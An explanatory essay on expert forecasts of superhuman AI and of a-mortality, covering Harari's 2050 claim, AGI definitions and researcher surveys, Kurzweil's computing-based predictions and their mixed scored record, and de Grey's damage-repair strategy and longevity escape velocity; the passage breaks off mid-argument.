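# Expert forecasts of superhuman AI and of a-mortality, and how reliable such forecasts have been

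## Harari's claim and the terms needed to judge it

In *Sapiens: A Brief History of Humankind*, a popular history published in English in 2014, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote, "A few serious scholars suggest that by 2050, some humans will become a-mortal". He chose "a-mortal" rather than "immortal" because such people could still die in a car crash, a war or some other fatal trauma. They would have no natural limit to life, so they would not die of old age. People often discuss this claim alongside the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass human beings within a few decades.

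The sentence about 2050 comes from a passage on what Harari calls the Gilgamesh Project, after the Sumerian king who set out to defeat death. Salon's *The Ideal of Progress* (2015), an excerpt from the book, includes the whole passage. In Harari's account, modern science treats death as a technical problem. People die because a heart fails or a tumour grows, and each failure has some technical remedy. He asks whether the project will take a hundred, five hundred or a thousand years, then gives some grounds for optimism. Genetic engineers had doubled the average life expectancy of a laboratory worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and nanotechnologists were developing a "bionic immune system" of millions of tiny robots that would open blocked blood vessels, destroy cancer cells and even reverse ageing. In the next sentence, the one about 2050, Harari reports the opinion of scholars he does not name,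 without endorsing it or giving it a probability. The passage does not mention AI.

### Who the scholars are

Harari returned to the subject in his next book, *Homo Deus* (2016; Hebrew edition 2015). In the chapter that became Open Magazine's *The Last Days of Death*, he writes that a growing minority of scientists and thinkers now speak openly of defeating death. His "notable examples" are the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Google had made a director of engineering in 2012. He also mentions the investors Bill Maris, who then ran Google's venture fund and had said that living to 500 was possible, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who had said that he preferred to fight death. But Harari ties the year 2050 only to Kurzweil and de Grey, and a few lines later he explains that the people they have in mind would be a-mortal rather than immortal. Both books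 use this unusual word and the same year, so it is safe to infer that the "few serious scholars" include at least these two.

Harari attributes to them a more specific claim than the line in *Sapiens*. In his account, they think anyone with a healthy body and a healthy bank account in 2050 will have a serious chance of putting off death ten years at a time. About every decade, such a person would go to a clinic for a treatment that cured illnesses, regenerated decaying tissue and upgraded hands, eyes and brain. Doctors would have invented something better before the next visit, so the medicine of 2050 would only have to keep people alive until the medicine of 2060. Longevity escape velocity is the usual name for the point at which medicine adds at least one year to a person's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes.

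The two books differ on what would make the forecast come true. *Sapiens* has some humans becoming a-mortal by 2050. In *Homo Deus*, a rich and healthy person in 2050 has good prospects of a-mortality, but the outcome depends on treatments that nobody will have invented by then. A sixty-year-old who began treatment in 2050 would be a hundred in 2090, an age that some people already reach. Nobody could therefore tell from people's ages in 2050 whether the forecast had been right.

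Harari himself does not believe the *Sapiens* sentence, and his own estimate is later by at least several decades. In *Homo Deus* he calls hopes of eternal youth in this century "premature" and says that whoever takes them too seriously will be bitterly disappointed. He notes that other experts expect the defeat of death by 2100 or 2200, and he doubts that even 2100 is late enough. In a 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, published by Edge, he said that people who count on overcoming death within 50 or 60 years will be "hugely disappointed". He called this only a guess and added that, as a historian, he could not say whether the biology or the computer science would work. In an interview with Abbany (2016), *Homo Deus, immortality and the infinite market*, for the German broadcaster DW, he said that it would not happen in the next 30 to 50 years but was feasible within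 a century or two. He does think the effort will eventually succeed, with each failed attempt leaving the next generation better placed.

### Two dates

The claim can involve two forecasts, a date by which AI surpasses human beings and a date by which medicine brings ageing under control. Kurzweil makes the control of ageing depend on AI, arguing from the growth of computing that machines will improve first and medicine will follow. De Grey bases his forecast on repairing the damage of ageing, which does not require machines more intelligent than biologists.

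A correct date for superhuman AI would therefore not be enough to date a-mortality. One would also need to know how long it takes to get from a very capable machine to a treatment that works in people. A-mortality also need not depend on superhuman AI, since biologists could in principle solve ageing even if AI stopped improving.

Harari connects the two events differently again. He told Abbany that overcoming old age requires people to decipher how the body and brain work, and that once they have this knowledge, outside algorithms may understand humans better than humans understand themselves and outperform them at almost any task. In this account, both events result from the same knowledge, and neither causes the other. He gives no date for superhuman AI. In the Edge conversation he declined to choose between 20, 50 and 100 years, and he separated intelligence from consciousness. He said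 computers might not become conscious for 500 years, if ever, but could quickly match or beat people at particular tasks such as driving a car or diagnosing disease, which is all most employers need.

### What it means for AI to surpass humans

A machine that beats people at one task is far less capable than one that beats them at everything, and most of the field's terms describe levels in between.

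Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known term and the most loosely defined. It roughly means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do jobs that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, independently coined the term in 2001 as the title for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. That book described AGI as a system with reasonable self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Only Gubrud's definition compares the system with humans, so a system could meet one definition and fail the other.

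Two recent attempts to define the term specify which human AI should be compared with. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) complain that the criteria shift whenever AI masters something new. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and give each a weight of 10%. They then score AI systems with tests adapted from those that psychologites use on people, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The definition leaves out physical skill, and they also warn that the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

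Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, though a different ten, and propose to compare each AI system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This gives each system a profile rather than a single score. A system that scored above the median on all ten faculties would be about as able as an ordinary adult. One in the 99th percentile on all ten would be far more able, but might still fall short of the best specialists, because a sample of the general population will contain few of them.

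Surveys of AI researchers mostly use the term HLMI, usually short for high-level machine intelligence, instead of AGI. In the surveys run by the research group AI Impacts, HLMI means machines that, without human help, could do any task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest of these surveys. Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do the work counts even if no one has bought it. The surveys also include a question about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Respondents give very different answers about the two milestones, even though they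 sound almost the same.

Other surveys have used the abbreviation HLMI for something easier. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, used HLMI to mean human-level machine intelligence and asked most respondents about machines that were collectively better than the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Machines could easily reach "most professions", "90% of tasks" and "every task" years apart, since the last few tasks may be the hardest. Comparing HLMI dates from different surveys is therefore of little use without checking how each survey defined the term.

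Superintelligence, the most demanding standard, means AI that is much better than the best humans in each field at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### Medians and calibration

Most forecasts of AI are given as a median. A single forecaster's median is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of happening. Someone whose median is 2040 thinks the event is as likely to happen by then as to happen later or never.

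A group's median forecast can mean either the middle answer or the date at which the group's average probability reaches 50%, and the two can differ. Suppose three people forecast AGI, and the years by which they give it even odds are 2030, 2040 and 2100. The middle answer is 2040. Their probabilities of AGI by 2040 are 80%, 50% and 5%, which average 45%. By 2050 they are 90%, 65% and 10%, which average 55%. The average therefore reaches 50% in about 2045, five years after the middle answer.

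Grace and colleagues take three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each set of three, and average the curves. The 50% year they publish is when the average curve reaches 50%, not the year by which half of the respondents expect HLMI.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. Judging calibration takes many forecasts. The arrival of AGI is one event, so we can hardly judge a forecaster's calibration from it and have to look at their record on other questions. The forecast that Harari passes on is even harder to score, because a "serious shot" at a-mortality might mean 10% or 60%.

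### How to measure ageing

Demographers track ageing with the mortality rate, the chance that a person of a given age dies within a year. Under the Gompertz law, which the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825, adult mortality rates rise exponentially with age, doubling roughly every seven to eight years. The rate at age *x* is *a* × *e*^(*bx*), where *a* sets the general level and *b* sets how steeply the rate climbs. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by *b*.

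If the yearly chance of death doubles every eight years, a person of 60 with a 1% chance of dying within the year has a 2% chance at 68, 4% at 76, 8% at 84 and 16% at 92. Half of a group of such 60-year-olds would be dead by their early eighties. If a treatment froze the rate at 1%, 1% of the survivors would still die each year, but half of the group would still be alive at 128. A-mortality would look roughly like this in the statistics, with a yearly chance of death that stops climbing with age but never reaches zero.

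Newspapers usually report a different figure, period life expectancy, which is the average length of life if people faced one calendar year's mortality rates at every age. It does not predict how long this year's babies will live, because they will face the rates of later years as they age. A bad epidemic can lower it for a year or two before it recovers. Because it is an average over everyone, deaths in childhood lower it a great deal. In seventeenth-century England, according to the *Sapiens* excerpt in Salon, 150 of every 1,000 newborns died in their first year and a third of all children died before fifteen. The modern figures are about five per 1,000 in the first year and seven per 1,000 before fifteen. Harari points out in *Homo Deus* that global life expectancy in 1900 was no higher than forty, while people who escaped hunger, infection and violence could live well into their seventies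 and eighties. Period life expectancy can therefore rise by decades because fewer children die, even if mortality still climbs just as steeply after sixty.

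## Kurzweil's argument from the growth of computing

Ray Kurzweil bases his forecasts of AI and of longer life on the same trend, the growth in the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil, whose inventions include machines that recognise text and speech, made the argument in three books: *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In 1999 he forecast that a computer would be able to pass for a human in conversation by 2029, and in 2005 he forecast that what he calls the Singularity would come in 2045. He has kept both dates, but he has changed his dates for the control of ageing several times.

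### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is a claim about evolution in general. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, which help create the next stage, so progress speeds up. He counts technology as a form of evolution because engineers design new computers using existing ones. He also describes a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on developing a technology as it gives better value, and this speeds up its development further.

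Progress with any particular method starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, forming an S-curve. Kurzweil argues that engineers switch to a new method when the old one nears its limit, so successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. He counts five such methods in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

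Kurzweil's main evidence was a graph of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second each delivered for $1,000. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his line curved upwards because the doubling time had shortened. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

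Kurzweil put this into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. Let *V* be the speed of computing per unit of cost and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, *V* = *c*₁*W*, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed, d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*. Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, whose solution is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. He then assumes that spending on computing, *N*, also grows exponentially, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to *N* times *V*. The solution is then a double exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

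The acceleration in this model comes entirely from the assumption about spending, and the model does not allow for improvements becoming harder to find. Kurzweil also shows in the appendix that under slightly different assumptions, knowledge would become infinite at a finite date. He prefers the double exponential because it matches the data available when he wrote.

His later figures match it less well. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation, with a doubling time of about 16 months. Doubling every year would have multiplied it by about 260,000. He chose the machines differently in the two books, so the comparison is rough, but by his own numbers growth has been exponential without speeding up.

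### The computing power of a brain

To get a date from the curve, Kurzweil needs an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In the 2001 essay he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In the 2005 book he used 10¹⁶ for a machine that reproduces the function of every brain region, and 10¹⁹ for one that simulates each neuron and connection in detail. Both times he concluded that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain in about 2023.

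We can check how much the date depends on the estimate. The 2005 appendix has a formula fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

*S* = 10^(6 × 3.4^*t* − 11)

Here *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, and *t* is the number of centuries since 1900. For 2023, *t* is 1.23 and 3.4^1.23 is about 4.5. The exponent is then about 6 × 4.5 − 11 = 16, so $1,000 buys about 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

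If the brain really does 100 times as many calculations per second, or 10¹⁸, then 6 × 3.4^*t* has to reach 29, which happens in about 2029. If it does 1,000 times as many, the expression has to reach 30, which happens in about 2031. A thousandfold underestimate therefore delays the date by eight or nine years. Kurzweil himself wrote in 2001 that being wrong by orders of magnitude would move the date by relatively few years.

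The delay is longer if growth does not accelerate. At one doubling every 16 months, a factor of 100 takes 6.6 doublings, or nearly nine years, and a factor of 1,000 takes ten doublings, or about thirteen years. Starting from 2023, the dates become 2032 and 2036. But $1,000 is an arbitrary budget. A company that pays $1 million for a machine gets 1,000 times as much computing, which offsets a thousandfold error in the brain estimate.

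So the estimate of the brain's computing power matters less than whether computing keeps improving on schedule. In 1999 Kurzweil forecast that a $4,000 computer, in 1999 dollars, would match the brain by 2019. The blog post *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compared this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and ran at about 11 trillion operations per second, and put the shortfall at about a thousandfold. That may be too harsh, because Kurzweil's figures after 2000 assume a type of calculation, suited to neural networks, that he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than the ordinary kind. Even so, the computer was ten to twenty times too slow, which is about five years of progress if speed doubles every 16 months.

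### Human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045

Kurzweil's test for human-level AI is the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse by text so well that people cannot tell it from a human. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he takes a valid pass to mean that the machine has mastered language and common sense. He has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much harder than usual. He also thinks that a machine able to pass would be far better than the best humans in most fields and would have to hide it, because solving any maths problem instantly would show that it was not a person. His 2029 date for human-level AI is therefore close to a date for superhuman AI.

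Kurzweil acknowledged in 2001 that fast hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for this. At the time, he found copying the brain the most compelling route to the software. Researchers would slice and scan frozen brains, improve the scanners that work from outside the skull, and by 2030 send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries to map it from within. He also described training large neural networks to understand language. He expected computers to read on their own by the 2010s, after which people could have them read all the world's literature.

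The training route is much closer to how today's language models came about. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil uses the history of neural networks to argue that software ideas often become practical only after hardware improves. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the Perceptron, an early one-layer network, told him in 1964 that adding layers would overcome its weaknesses. Networks with many layers were impractical until the 2010s because they needed so much computing power and training data. Kurzweil estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys grew by a factor of 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016.

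Kurzweil has described the Singularity differently over time, in 2001 as technological change so rapid that it ruptures human history, and in 2024 as people merging with AI and extending their minds many millions of times over. His date for it comes from projections of computing hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the argument of his 2005 book. By the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world was already spending more than $100 billion a year on computing. Even if spending did not rise, a year's purchases would then come to 10²⁵ calculations per second, a tenth of his figure for all human brains together. After another decade or so of growth, machines would far outstrip humanity. The hardware trend cannot show how much machine computation it takes to disrupt society, and AI Impacts notes that this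 last step is a guess.

### From computing to medicine

The medical half of Kurzweil's argument is that as computers simulate more of biology, medicine will come to improve at the pace of computing. In an extract from his 2024 book, which Fortune published as *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (2024), he forecasts that by the end of the 2020s simulators will produce some of the key evidence on a drug's safety and effectiveness in hours rather than the years that clinical trials take. A simulated trial could also include far more patients than a real one, with many more combinations of illnesses and backgrounds.

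Kurzweil divides what follows into "bridges", each of which keeps people alive until the next is ready. The first is the healthy living and medicine already available, and the second is biotechnology, including the drugs he expects AI to discover in the 2020s. These would not cure ageing, but they would carry many people to the third, medical nanorobots in the 2030s. The nanorobots would destroy every type of pathogen, monitor the blood, and adjust its hormones, nutrients, oxygen and toxins, taking over work that organs such as the pancreas do now. He argues that the natural immune system needs this help because natural selection did little to protect people against the diseases of old age when most of them died young. By the end of the 2030s, he writes, people will "largely be able to overcome diseases and the aging process".

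The fourth bridge is a backup copy of a person's mind, which Kurzweil expects to become realistic as the Singularity approaches in the mid-2040s. This goes beyond a-mortality, since even a fatal accident would not destroy the copy. Whether a mind restored from the copy would be the same person is, he says, a philosophical question and not a scientific one.

Longevity escape velocity comes early in this sequence, before the nanorobots have done most of their work. The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, cites several of the earlier dates in *Futurist predictions*, from forecasts made in 1999, 2001 and 2016. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026) and Business Today reported the latest date in June 2026.

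| Year of forecast | What Kurzweil forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Life expectancy above 100 by 2019 and 120 by 2029 | Luu |
| 2001 | More than a year added per year "within ten years", so by 2011 | 2001 essay, quoted by Luu |
| 2016 | Escape velocity by 2029 | Luu |
| 2024 | Escape velocity by around 2030, for "the most diligent and informed people" | Kurzweil, extract from the 2024 book |
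| 2024 | Escape velocity by 2029 | Interviews |
| 2026 | Escape velocity by 2032 | The News International; Business Today |

Luu complains that Kurzweil pushes the date back by more than a year for each year that passes. He did so between 2001 and 2016, when the date moved 18 years, from 2011 to 2029. Over the next decade it moved only three years, to 2032. But two of those three years were added after the 2024 book, so lately the date has moved back about one year for each year that passes. The forecast for 2011 has failed, and so has the one that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019.

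Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that Kurzweil still expects people to die from accidents, violence and infections. This is close to what Harari means by a-mortality, but Kurzweil puts the turning point in 2032, 18 years before Harari's date of 2050.

### Objections and replies

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published the best-known reply to Kurzweil in MIT Technology Review in 2011. They argued that science runs into a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that researchers find more variation among neurons the more closely they look, so the brain gets harder to understand as they learn more. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must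 understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They argued that the first of these would take a massive acceleration of science to achieve by 2045.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen did not appear to have read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He also argued that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which holds far less information than a full description of the finished wiring. In the 2001 essay he had already used the Human Genome Project as an example. Critics had said it would take thousands of years at the speed of the first machines, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

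Events since 2011 have favoured Kurzweil on AI, though for a different reason. Engineers built the language models of the 2020s by training networks on huge amounts of data, without first having to understand the brain. The complexity brake is a better objection to the medical forecast, because a treatment for ageing has to work in the bodies people already have, whereas engineers can build a mind that works differently from a brain.

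Another objection is that whoever draws a curve of computing progress chooses which machines to plot. Kurzweil's 2001 graph used "famous" machines, and the 2024 graph uses the best value for money that any machine achieved, so neither describes a typical computer. Luu thinks the acceleration came from the choice of points, because Kurzweil added one much older point to a series from the silicon era and fitted a curve that was bound to bend upwards. Luu adds that chip engineers of the time expected the fastest growth to be temporary, and that undergraduates learned this in class.

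Kurzweil defends the cost of a calculation as the right measure because it captures every kind of improvement, not only smaller transistors. In the 2024 book he says that he limited the graph to programmable computers to keep the machines comparable, and that rougher figures for older devices extend the trend back to the 1880s. The 11,200-fold gain since 2005 supports Kurzweil's claim of continued exponential growth and Luu's view of the acceleration.

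The writer Kevin Kelly objected to the idea of a turning point because an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere. From any point on it, the past looks flat and the future looks steep. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replied that he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is difficult to see, rather than a point of infinite growth. This does not answer Kelly's objection, because the curve does not show how far ahead people can see. In 2024 Kurzweil still wrote that the world had entered "the sharply steepening part" of the exponential in the early 2020s.

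The most serious problem for the longevity dates is that more computing power does not necessarily produce working treatments. Gefen points out that most work on ageing is still in cell studies, animal trials or preliminary human research, and that much of it targets particular diseases of old age. Business Today adds that many therapies that look promising in the laboratory have problems in human testing. Kurzweil accepts that a simulation might miss something and pass a dangerous drug as safe, and he expects political and bureaucratic resistance. He replies that faster approval would also save lives and that the technology will prevail because it works. In June 2026 he told an interviewer that trials on "simulated humans" would be happening by 2030.

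This assumes that the simulators will be accurate. To show that they are, researchers would have to compare the simulators' predictions with what happens in real people, which could take many years for a treatment meant to slow ageing.

Judging by Kurzweil's own numbers, progress in computing does not seem to carry over to lifespan at anything like the same rate. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, which Luu considers a generous rounding up. In 2026, according to Business Today, he put the gain at about five months. Over that period, by the figures in the 2024 book, computing became thousands of times cheaper and the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by 99.997%, a factor of more than 30,000. The yearly gain in life expectancy did not rise, though it has to more than double for escape velocity.

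### How his earlier predictions turned out

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019 that can be checked, but the results vary greatly depending on who checks them.

| Scored by | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 statements | 30% | 57% |
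| Armstrong's later volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59 predictions for dates up to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

Kurzweil reached his 86% by counting 115 predictions as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. In another count he gave himself 102 out of 108.

Stuart Armstrong, who studies predictions about AI, was not satisfied with the accuracy ratings he found online, so he organised his own check. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine people rated as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Volunteers on the website Youtopia rated the same list more harshly. The table counts "weakly true" as right and "weakly false" as wrong, and leaves out the undecided ratings. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor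 at assessing himself.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and the predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The volunteers unanimously rated five statements false, all of them about virtual reality or touch at a distance. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue, followed by the statement that privacy would remain a political problem despite near-unbreakable encryption.

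Luu used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions because an article repeating the 86% figure had cited it. Luu left out predictions too vague to judge and found 4 of the remaining 59 correct. Counting a few arguable ones as correct would raise the result to 7 out of 62, or 11%. The list omits some of Kurzweil's successes, such as his 1990 forecast that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which happened in 1997. It also omits failures, including his early forecasts of life expectancy.

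These people disagree partly because they scored different predictions. Luu's list includes many for 2019, which Armstrong's volunteers also found less accurate than those for 2009. But most of the disagreement comes from different scoring rules. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized computers came true, while a more lenient judge could call it weakly true. Splitting a prediction into parts also raises Kurzweil's score. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, which makes half of the prediction right, although the prediction as a whole was wrong.

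Scorers also differ on what it means for a technology to be in use. Kurzweil often seems to count a technology once people can buy it, whereas others require it to be part of ordinary life. A forecaster who counts his own predictions as correct when they come true a year or two late will also score higher than one whom others hold to the stated date.

The same ratings can produce different scores depending on how they are combined. Luu objects to adding up all the ratings for 2019, because volunteers could skip statements, and prefers to average the ratings for each statement. Only 3 of the 105 statements then round to "true". Skipping cannot explain much of the difference, because the average volunteer rated 91 statements. Averaging has its own bias, because a statement needs near-unanimous support to count as true. If three quarters of the volunteers call a statement true and the rest call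 it weakly false, the average is weakly true.

These percentages don't account for how hard the predictions were. Armstrong argues that even 30% is far better than chance, because most of the predictions were specific claims with many ways to be wrong. Luu replies that the correct ones tended to be safe, such as wide use of cochlear implants, which had been spreading steadily since before 1999. Nobody has scored other people's forecasts from 1999 in the same way, so it is hard to say whether Kurzweil did better than an informed contemporary would have.

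His mistakes seem to follow a pattern. A reader who commented on Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software. Speech recognition and live translation, for example, had arrived only in the few years before 2019, and few people in 1999 would have predicted them by extrapolating from the methods of the time. If so, Kurzweil's record gives more reason to take seriously his date for human-level AI than his date for escape velocity.

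## De Grey's argument from repairing the damage of ageing

Aubrey de Grey, the other person to whom Harari attributes the 2050 date, argues that ageing is an accumulation of only seven types of damage, and that doctors could learn to repair each type without fully understanding how the body works. De Grey was a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge who taught himself biology. He is now president of the LEV Foundation, a non-profit that tests combinations of treatments on mice and is named after longevity escape velocity.

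### Seven kinds of damage

In de Grey's account, metabolism, the chemistry that keeps the body alive, causes damage as a side effect. The body can work around a modest amount, and people become frail and ill only once there is too much. De Grey (2006), in *Modest and dramatic human life extension*, infers this threshold because damage builds up throughout life, but people who look after their health notice little loss of function until about halfway through. If doctors could bring the damage back below the threshold, they would postpone the illnesses of old age, even though metabolism went on causing damage.

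Most researchers who want to extend life have tried to slow the damage down instead. De Grey thinks this has little future in humans. Slowing leaves existing damage in place, so it does least for people who are already old. The best-known method, calorie restriction, means feeding animals much less than they would choose to eat. De Grey estimates that it adds roughly six months to a year of life in every species studied, which is a lot for a mouse and very little for a person. BBVA OpenMind's *Why Is Aging Still Resisting Medical Intervention?* explains the similar gain across species by proposing that animals evolved this response to survive famines, which come equally often for long-lived and short-lived species. Drugs that imitate calorie restriction would have the same limit.

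De Grey calls his alternative Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. His list of damage to repair includes any change in the body that is a side effect of metabolism and eventually accumulates enough to do harm.

| Damage | What goes wrong | Proposed therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Cell loss and shrinkage | Tissues lose cells faster than they replace them | Stem cells, growth factors, exercise |
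| Senescent or toxic cells | Unwanted cells survive and harm their surroundings | Destroying those cells |
| Cancer-causing changes to nuclear DNA | Cells divide without control | WILT: removing cells' ability to lengthen their telomeres, the caps on chromosomes, so that tumours cannot keep growing |
| Mutations in mitochondria | The cell's power supply deteriorates | Putting copies of the genes for 13 mitochondrial proteins into the cell nucleus |
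| Aggregates inside cells | Waste builds up that the cell cannot digest | Enzymes from microbes that can digest it |
| Aggregates outside cells | Waste builds up between cells | Stimulating the immune system to clear it |
| Crosslinks outside cells | Chemical bonds between proteins stiffen tissues such as arteries | Drugs that break the bonds |

Two of these therapies do not repair the damage. Cells with backup copies of the mitochondrial genes would still have damaged mitochondrial DNA, but the damage would no longer matter. WILT would leave the cancerous mutations in place but stop the tumour from growing large enough to kill.

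The argument depends on the list being complete. De Grey leaves out mutations in nuclear DNA that do not lead to cancer, because he thinks they accumulate too slowly to cause harm until people live several times as long as they do now. He admits that this is controversial. If he is wrong, people could have all seven repairs and still not live much longer than they do now.

### How fast medicine would have to improve

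The idea of escape velocity comes from a calculation about death rates, which de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, set out in a review of a book on the economics of longer life. Under the Gompertz law, the mortality rate at age *x* is proportional to *e*^(*bx*). At the ages when most people die, *b* is about 0.1, so each birthday raises the risk of death by about 10%. Now suppose that medicine also lowers the risk at every age by a proportion *r* each year. Someone who starts with a mortality rate of *m*₀ is *t* years older after *t* years, but medicine has also had *t* years to improve. Their rate is then

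*m*(*t*) = *m*₀ × *e*^(*bt*) × *e*^(−*rt*) = *m*₀ × *e*^((*b* − *r*)*t*)

The person's own risk grows at *b* − *r*. If *r* is smaller than *b*, the risk keeps rising, but more slowly. If the two are equal, the risk stays constant, and if *r* is larger, the risk falls as the person gets older. The threshold is therefore a fall in mortality of about 10% a year at all ages. De Grey called this "actuarial escape velocity" in the paper. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) credits him with coining the now usual term, "longevity escape velocity", in the same year.

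Take a group of 70-year-olds who each have a 2% chance of dying within the year, and let *b* be 0.1.

| Yearly fall in mortality | Mortality rate at 80 | Mortality rate at 90 | Age by which half have died |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 14.8% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.5% | 9.9% | 87 |
| 10% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 105 |
| 12% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 129 |

A fall of 2% a year gives the typical member of this group less than two extra years. At 10%, they are a-mortal in the statistical sense, although half of them still die by 105. At 12%, the risk of death shrinks so fast that its sum over all future years is finite, and the formula implies that about 37% of the group would never die. In practice they would eventually die, because better medicine does not prevent every accident.

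A fall of exactly 10% holds each person's risk of death at the level it had reached when the improvement started, so how long people live depends heavily on their age at that point. Half of a group of 90-year-olds, with a constant risk of 15% a year, would be dead within five years, while half of a group of 40-year-olds, with a risk of 0.1% a year, would still be alive after almost 700 years. This difference explains de Grey's claim that, if the 10% fall continued indefinitely, the first 1,000-year-old would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first 150-year-old.

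The arithmetic is sound, but it leaves open whether medicine could cut mortality by 10% a year, at every age, indefinitely. De Grey complained that the book he was reviewing did not consider falls of more than 2%, but actual falls have been far below 10%.

### Why the first repairs would not be enough

De Grey answers that early repairs would keep people alive until better ones are developed. He does not expect the first therapies to repair all the damage, and *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, an extract from his 2007 book, explains why repeating them would not work for long. Suppose a treatment makes 60-year-olds biologically 20 years younger by removing the damage that is easy to repair. By the time they are 80, they are biologically 60 again. But they now have only 20 years' worth of easy damage and 80 years' worth of difficult damage, so the same treatment might make them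 only ten years younger, and a third treatment would do even less.

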